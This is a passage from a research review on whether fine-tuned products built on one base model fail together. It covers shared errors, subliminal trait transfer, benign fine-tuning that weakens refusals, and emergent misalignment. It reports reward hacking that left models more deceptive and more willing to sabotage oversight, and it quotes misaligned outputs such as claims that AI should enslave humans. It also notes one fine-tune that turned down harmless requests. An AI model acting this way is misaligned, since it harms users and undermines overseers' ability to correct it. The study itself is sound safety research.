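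Models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 predictions from three competing companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions, in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Two models can also share mistakes when their answers differ in meaning. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Compression software shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so answers that compress better together have more patterns in common. Pairs with more patterns in common chose the same wrong answers more often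 on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, averaging 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the researchers controlled for these shared patterns, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. If that applies to customized products, an auditor should not assume that two products fail independently just because their answers differ in meaning.

So separately trained models already share many errors, and starting from the same model adds to the overlap. The leaderboard figures suggest that the overlap increases modestly when models share only a company or a design, and the Llama pair suggests that it increases a lot when models are closely related. A direct test would fine-tune many copies of one model on different businesses' data, do the same with several unrelated models of equal accuracy, and count how often the models in each group failed on the same inputs.

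### From wrong answers to harmful conduct

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, mostly on multiple-choice tests. A model that answers every chemistry question correctly can still explain to the wrong person how to make a poison. Wrong answers depend largely on pretraining, while refusals depend much more on the provider's later training. Harmful failures could be more correlated than wrong answers because every deployment of one version starts with the same later training, or less correlated because fine-tuning can weaken that training by different amounts in different products.

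*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* comes closer to a real harm by simulating hiring. Each firm used a language model to score the same résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 percent received none. If every firm had used the same model in the same way, 75 percent would have received none, because all the firms would have picked the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily a failure. But using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, even though the models' errors were highly correlated.

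Tieman and Markou leave agents, which act through tools, to future work, but they cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had authorized, and few of them refused. Those agents were in contact and may have influenced one another, so the case is weak evidence about products that never communicate.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

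Research on subliminal learning measures a model's preferences instead of its test scores. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can acquire another's trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats, and ask it to name its favorite animal. The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models.

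Their explanation depends on a shared starting point. Suppose the student has weights Φ₀ and the teacher has Φ₀ + ΔΦ_T, where ΔΦ_T is a small change that includes the love of cats. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly *J*ΔΦ_T, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. In a simplified version of the argument, the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference:

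$$\Delta\Phi_S = \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta\Phi_T$$

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta\Phi_S \cdot \Delta\Phi_T = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\Phi_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the training inputs are only numbers. A student trained to imitate the teacher on one subject can therefore pick up some of its behavior on others. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The argument doesn't establish how much of the trait will pass to the student, and it fits a fine-tuned teacher better than one that was only prompted.

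Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested how much a shared starting point matters. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differ in their initial weights (the random numbers set before pretraining), the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any student in a control group, whose teacher had no such preference.

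| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Fine-tuned versions of one provider's model belong in the top row because they start from the same pretrained weights. The other rows show that transfer can also occur between models with different starting weights, but it is much weaker.

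Other experiments disagree about how much weaker the transfer of traits is between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that, in all eight comparisons, a separately trained Pythia model acquired the trait at least as well as one that shared the teacher's starting weights. The separately trained model and the teacher came from the same family, and the paper's explanation is that they had learned to represent tokens in similar ways. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers prompted a Qwen teacher to say that it was GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's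 outputs then ranked GPT first among possible identities, although the researchers had removed the names of all those identities from the data. Animal and plant preferences transferred more weakly between those two families.

A provider might use one of its own models to write training examples for both the bank and the tutoring company. If that model has an unwanted trait, both fine-tunes might acquire it, even if a filter removes visible signs of the trait from the examples. These experiments mostly transferred a fondness for an animal, though, and a harmful tendency might be easier or harder to transfer.

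The method of fine-tuning also matters. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned model. But full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when they added enough data, and Tang and colleagues observed the same kind of transfer, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA seems too strong. Even so, the effect is greatest with small adapters, which are the cheapest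 way for an operator to customize a model.

Two products could also acquire the same trait but show it differently, because the system prompt can determine whether the trait appears. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals when that prompt was present. With Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9 percent, below the original model's 8.9 percent.

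## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken safety in the same way everywhere?

Most businesses fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a bank's agent the names of the bank's accounts or making a tutoring company's explanations shorter. Even when the training data contains nothing harmful, fine-tuning may make the model more willing to help with dangerous requests.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers trained each on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then sent it harmful instructions. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge rated highly harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

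Fine-tuning is one of the main things that could make deployments of one model fail independently, but if it removes refusals from nearly all of them, it gives them a shared weakness.

### Why harmless data can undo a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the problem to the first words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful instructions. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. Models learn in pretraining that a text opening like a refusal usually continues like one.

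Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. Let *h* be a harmful answer to request *x*, and let *h*₁ be its first token. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. The chance that it continues once it has started can stay as high as before. When Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, the probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42 percent of the time.

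A customer's training can easily disturb such a thin layer of protection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless set of summarized conversations, with and without a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer. Harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent without the penalty but only to 3.2 percent with it, and the summaries were nearly as good. So the fragility was already in the original model, and every customer who fine-tunes that model starts with it.

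Later work has mostly kept and extended this account. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as a known property of current models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training stays shallow because, once a model has written the start of a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. The same paper shows that attackers can also get past safety training by inserting text in the middle of an answer. Providers can make safety training deeper, though. The training order in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale.

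Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied the network's layers instead of the positions in the answer. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise a model's compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. The internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for compliance now started earlier and grew stronger. Copying internal activity between the original and the fine-tuned model showed that the last layers controlled which signal determined the response. A few safety examples could restore the refusals.

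Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on random examples weakened safety about as much as fine-tuning on the small number of unusual examples that some earlier researchers had blamed, whose training updates conflict with the safety training. Even the examples with the least conflict did about as much damage. An operator therefore probably can't rely on screening the data to keep a model safe.

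Two studies suggest that refusals weaken when a model learns answers unlike those it would have given. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, and it became far less harmful than when they used the human-written answers. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model and found that the share of its Korean answers flagged by a safety classifier rose by 14.1 percentage points. Two random weight changes of the same size moved that share by less than half a point.

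### Sixteen fine-tunes, fifteen declines

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning across four models and several kinds of harmless data. They trained every model the same way, using LoRA adapters and a single pass through the data, and averaged its refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives each change in average refusal rate in percentage points.

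| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

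Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in the other. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, all 15 changes would be falls about once in 33,000 attempts. The cases aren't independent, since they share four models and five datasets, but chance is still a poor explanation.

The size of the safety loss depends on both the training subject and the starting model, so an operator can't predict it from the shared weights alone. Llama-3.2-3B could lose 6 points when fine-tuned on mathematics and 65 when fine-tuned on code, while a different starting model could lose almost nothing on the same code. For the three subjects on which all four models have results, an analysis of variance attributes about half of the variation to the subject and a quarter to the starting model. The remaining quarter comes from particular combinations of the two, or from noise.

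### Exceptions to the shared direction

The strongest evidence against a universal decline in safety comes from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with the help of a Gemini model and translated them into eight more languages, keeping the meaning the same. They then used the examples to fine-tune six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and evaluated 357 models in total, including repeats and variations.

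The results depended on the model, the training language and the test language. After fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma model often complied with twice as many harmful requests as before, except when the training was in Irish. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer in every language but Chinese. The larger Gemma model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many in Portuguese, although a safety test in English would have shown a decrease.

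The smallest Qwen model may be an exception because training made it worse at following instructions, since it also complied less with harmless requests. That doesn't explain the larger Gemma model's result. In Seth and colleagues' experiment, the Gemma model of that size lost 26.4 points after training on general instructions, while Hawkins and colleagues saw almost no change after English training. Both used data connected with Dolly, but Hawkins and colleagues had a Gemini model write new examples based on it. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so the answers may have been closer to what Gemma would have written anyway. If so, what Fraser and colleagues found with self-written answers would explain part of the difference, but the Seth and Hawkins studies also used different tests and settings.

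Publicly released fine-tunes show a similar mixture. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted 2,688 public fine-tunes and adapters of four small models on Hugging Face, and another 3,353 of Llama-3.1-8B. Few of their descriptions deal with safety. A keyword filter selected 1,298 descriptions for the small models, and a judge model found that only 147 of these documented a safety purpose or safety measures. A business that downloads one of these fine-tunes may know little about how fine-tuning affected the model's refusals.

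Han and Takahashi tested 11 public fine-tunes of two small models against the official assistants built from the same starting weights. Eight did worse on a group of five safety tests and three did better. One that scored 14 points worse had been trained on a dataset about content safety. The one that improved most, by 18 points, also scored almost 30 points worse on tests of whether it answers harmless requests, so it had become more reluctant in general. We can't use 8 in 11 to estimate the rate among ordinary customers, because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately included models whose makers wanted to remove refusals.

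Fine-tuning on harmless data usually weakens a model's refusals, but it can also leave them unchanged or strengthen them, depending on the starting model and the data.

### Damage that an overall score can miss

Two fine-tunes may lose the same number of refusals but on different subjects. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan cases, much as the bank might. Its refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But on prompts that tried to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that used protected attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. If the bank had run only the general test, it would have seen a small decline and probably released the product.

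*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined the same problem more systematically. In the main experiments, Kaplan asked two models one set of questions about whether they would take more resources than a task needs and another about whether they would accept being stopped or modified, with each question in six wordings. A third set tested whether the models refused harmful requests. As a check, Kaplan compared two samples of answers from one unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

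Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behavior, two clearly changed, but the average over all seven did not. Correct advice had far less effect, so Kaplan's larger shifts are better evidence about emergent misalignment than about a careful hospital's fine-tune. In both cases, an average can hide changes in individual behaviors.

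Deployment settings can also hide a change in behavior caused by fine-tuning. One of the models Kaplan tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on three-quarters harmful data behaved like the one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model's behavior steadily worsened as the harmful share grew. If two operators ran the same fine-tuned model, and one left reasoning on while the other turned it off to save money, only the second would see the failures.

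Fine-tuning can change other traits as well. In three of the four settings in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), it worsened a behavior it had not targeted, while in the fourth it improved one. Training on code, for example, made a model more prone to stereotypes, and training on medical questions made one less truthful.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Fraser and colleagues measured how much trivial choices affect the results. They fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, saving 150 versions in all. They kept the settings the same but used five different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Every fine-tuned version was substantially more harmful than its starting model, which supports a shared direction of change. But one Llama model trained on Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on the same harmfulness test, depending on the seed and on the random sampling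 of its answers.

Seth and colleagues' table relies on one seed per result, so those nine points are a rough guide to how much its results might vary by chance. All four mathematics results and Qwen's result for code are smaller than nine points, so they could easily be noise. The other 11 are at least 15 points, and a difference between 0.3 and 64.5 is far too large to be noise. The choice of test can matter more than the seed. In the same study, the medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 percent of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1 percent on another.

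The judge can also treat a model differently after fine-tuning, which is a harder problem. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when comparing a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the random noise came from the models, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. The classifier judging its answers then flagged 17.9 percent of the Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 percent, and showed no detectable change in English. But the classifier's bias probably changed, because the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that it flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points. It was apparently reacting in part to the fine-tuned model's style.

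Native Korean speakers then read the answers without knowing which model had written them. One reader, a member of the research team, found no increase in harmful answers. Three readers from outside the team found an increase about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier had reported. So harmful answers did increase, but by less than the classifier's estimate. If classifiers tend to misclassify the style of fine-tuned models as harmful, many fine-tunes will seem to become less safe together, partly because of measurement error.

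The Korean increase did not depend on Korean training data. When the researchers removed all of it, the classifier still flagged about 18 percent of the answers. A company that fine-tunes in English and Chinese could therefore weaken its product's refusals in a language it did not test.

### From weaker refusals to joint failures

When fine-tuning raises the failure rates of several deployments, they fail together more often, even if their failures are independent. Suppose the bank's agent and the tutor each give harmful answers to 1 percent of dangerous requests, and separate fine-tunes raise both rates to 15 percent. If their failures are uncorrelated, the share of dangerous requests on which both fail rises 225-fold, from 0.01 to 2.25 percent.

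Failures will also be somewhat correlated if different fine-tunes weaken safety on the same subjects. The 2023 experiments suggest that they often do. For both models and every harmless dataset tested, malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the subjects where safety weakened most. The researchers suspected that the original safety training, or perhaps the pretraining data, had covered subjects unevenly.

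Subjects on which two products are both weak act like the difficult inputs that Eckhardt and Lee described, so the products can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It is unclear how much more often, because the studies report how many refusals each fine-tune lost but seldom which ones. Nikkumbh and colleagues have released every answer from their experiments, including some from one model fine-tuned separately on instructions and on news summaries. Anyone could use these answers to count how often two such fine-tunes fail on the same request.

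## How can training on one narrow task make a model harmful in general?

A model with weakened refusals does harm mainly when asked for something harmful, while emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

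The bank and the tutoring company train on unrelated data. Whether any resulting harms are also unrelated depends on why the harm spreads beyond the subject of the training.

### Six thousand insecure answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the experiment that first revealed this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. Unexpectedly, some of its answers on other subjects praised Nazi ideology, gave plainly illegal advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

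To measure this, researchers sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

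The eight questions make the effect look larger than a fairer sample would. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the researchers selected them afterwards because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Neither figure measures how often a bank's customers would get a harmful answer, since few customers ask a support agent questions such as how it would rule the world. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm.

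Betley and colleagues ran three control experiments. In one, they fine-tuned the model on secure code, which did not produce similar behavior. In another, they used the same insecure code as in the original experiment, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This did not produce similar behavior either, so the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because it is being helpful when it gives a teacher insecure code but not when it slips that code into a customer's program.

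The third control was a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model did become broadly misaligned, yet it usually still refused openly harmful requests. A bank that checked only whether its fine-tuned agent still refused such requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

### Bad advice, bad numbers and bad rewards

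Many other kinds of training have the same effect. Wang and colleagues generated wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the eight sets made it broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for operators to find.

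Even fine-tuning on lists of numbers can make a model harmful. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results, which often contained numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test using sequences from a GPT-4.1 model already misaligned by training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, but the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. Subliminal learning can therefore transfer harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones, such as a fondness for cats.

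Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment, as Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, for giving wrong answers. Since rewards carry so little information, the researchers suspect that the training drew on something already represented in the model.

Results are mixed for reward hacking, which means earning rewards through loopholes instead of doing the task. Betley and colleagues cite work in which it led to emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment.

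Few businesses would train on data that is entirely wrong, so Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was insecure. A bank with occasional mistakes in its support chats would be well below those levels, but Wang and colleagues point out that deliberate poisoning can work with far fewer bad examples.

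### How much of the effect is measurement?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on humanlike failures in AI often claims more than its evidence supports. When they rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. For a model fine-tuned on legal data, the rate was 27 percent if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42 percent if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the probabilities the judge assigned to each score removed that ambiguity and gave 33 percent.

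They also fine-tuned a small Llama model separately on two harmless but odd datasets. One contained 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects, and the other 200 sensible answers involving excrement. The judge rated 5.88 percent of the first model's coherent answers as misaligned, and 4.52 percent of the second's. Earlier work had found about 4 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Rates of this size therefore don't show that a model has learned malice from malicious data. The model may instead have lost some of its safety training or general ability because the new data was unusual.

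This is a serious problem for small effects and for comparisons between studies that use different judges. It matters less when the same judge applies the same rule to both models and the rates are 20 percent and zero. Even then, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, a single rate does not show which behaviors changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for ordinary damage from fine-tuning by comparing each insecure-code model with a version trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Insecure code is a relatively weak trigger, however. Wang and colleagues cite 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time after training on narrow datasets designed to produce a stronger effect.

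Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues, however, doubt that stopping early is a simple remedy, because in their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, coding performance kept improving after misalignment had begun to rise. The best stopping point probably depends on the model and the data, and an operator who isn't testing for misalignment wouldn't know where it was.

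### Why would the harm spread?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two kinds of explanation. In one, the inference account, a model learns in pretraining that an author's traits tend to go together. For example, someone who hides security holes in a customer's program may well also give reckless medical advice. Training on insecure code then acts as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and the model uses its representation of that author on every subject.

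A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Let *a* stand for a type of author and *D* for the training data. The answer to a new question *x* is then a weighted average over types:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid D)$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1 percent probability that the author is reckless. A reckless author writes insecure code 80 percent of the time and a careful one 5 percent of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of recklessness by 16. After three examples, the probability of a reckless author is about 98 percent. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both types of author would supply it, and the probability stays at 1 percent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but according to the inference account, it does something similar.

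According to the accumulation account, training on a narrow task causes general harm as a by-product of optimizing for that task. Training changes whichever weights help with the task, but some of them also affect unrelated behavior, and the changes add up.

If the accumulation account is right, the bank's training and the tutor's training might each damage the model in a different way. If the inference account is right, the original weights both companies started from already contain a representation of a reckless author, and very different datasets can activate it.

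*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for the inference account. Researchers put the same harmful sports advice in a model's input, either as demonstrations of how to answer or as a document. Human raters who didn't know which version the model had seen judged 26.3 percent of its answers broadly misaligned after the demonstrations and 1.3 percent after the document. The difference therefore came from the text's role in the conversation.

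### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and many have a recognizable meaning. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the thousand whose activity rose most.

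A feature can become more active without causing the misalignment, so the researchers tested these features by steering. They added a feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, as the model wrote. The strongest of the ten features they selected, which they named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

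Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad characters because they make those answers more likely. In support of this, some misaligned o3-mini models mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning. The toxic feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. An operator's fine-tuning could therefore move a model in a harmful direction without visibly changing its answers.

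Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features associated with a normal assistant, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Strengthening one of these features brought the misalignment rate below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features similar to GPT-4o's in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Many companies' models are pretrained on data of this kind.

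### Finding the structure before the fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead looked for a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral system prompt, then fed that response back to it under two others, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this with varied descriptions gave four main directions of difference for each of four subjects. Each set of four directions defines a subspace of the 5,120 dimensions in which the activity can vary.

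The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The subspace for programming, one of the four subjects, also lay mostly within the shared part. Nadaf checked whether the method had merely found a difference in writing style, and about 82 percent of the shared subspace lay outside the corresponding subspace for style.

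The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while keeping its activity out of that subspace. If *h* is the activity at some layer and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Fine-tuning made 27.7 percent of answers misaligned, averaged over 83 groups of test prompts. When a specific subspace was removed, none were misaligned, but removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent.

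Nadaf then took the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, and added a direction *v* from the same subspace:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

As the strength α increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Comparison |
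|---|---|---|
| Keep activity out of the subspace during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without it, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Add a direction from the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% before, no increase with a random direction |
| Remove the subspace from the activity after fine-tuning | About a third lower | Almost unchanged with a random subspace |
| Keep weight updates out of the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without it |

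In the last two rows, removing the subspace from a finished fine-tune eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the misalignment may not depend only on that subspace once it has formed. Blocking changes to the weights along the same directions had no effect, which suggests that training activates the structure indirectly through other weights.

Nadaf also examined three published adapters for this model, which other researchers had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Nadaf measured how each adapter shifted the model's activity and removed what all such shifts have in common. The remaining shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Training on the financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on the medical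 advice had a smaller effect on answers to financial questions.

### How far does this settle the question?

Nadaf's results favor the inference account, since the structure existed before the harmful training and could produce the harm without that training. But they come from one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. Keeping activity out of the subspace also destroyed the narrow behavior the training was meant to teach, as the model's score for giving bad advice in the field it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't rule out that the operation removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or raised its alignment scores in general, instead of removing something specific to misalignment.

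The evidence on intent is weaker still. To detect small changes, Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of a misaligned answer *a*⁺ and an aligned answer *a*⁻ to each test question *q*:

$$M = \text{average of } \left[\log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)\right]$$

The first training step on insecure code would raise *M* more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. This held for 69 percent of the groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that both datasets shared. After full training, the judged answers did not show the expected difference. The insecure-code versions had misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent, and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0 percent. Gupta and colleagues warn about small rates like these. Their criticism weakens Nadaf's result much less, because that difference was between 27.7 percent and zero, was measured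 with the same judge, questions and rules, and was not reproduced by a random subspace.

It's also unclear whether pretraining or the provider's later training created the structure, because Nadaf used a model that had already been through both. This makes no difference for the bank and the tutor, because the provider completed both stages before either company received the weights.

An operator that discovered the problem might try to reverse it. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on secure code, and about 120 examples reduced its misalignment almost to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such quick recoveries, because the one it reports was largely due to a difference in answer length. After matching the lengths, its researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. Nadaf points out that the length difference was in that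 study's own retraining data, so it doesn't explain away the recovery Wang and colleagues saw.

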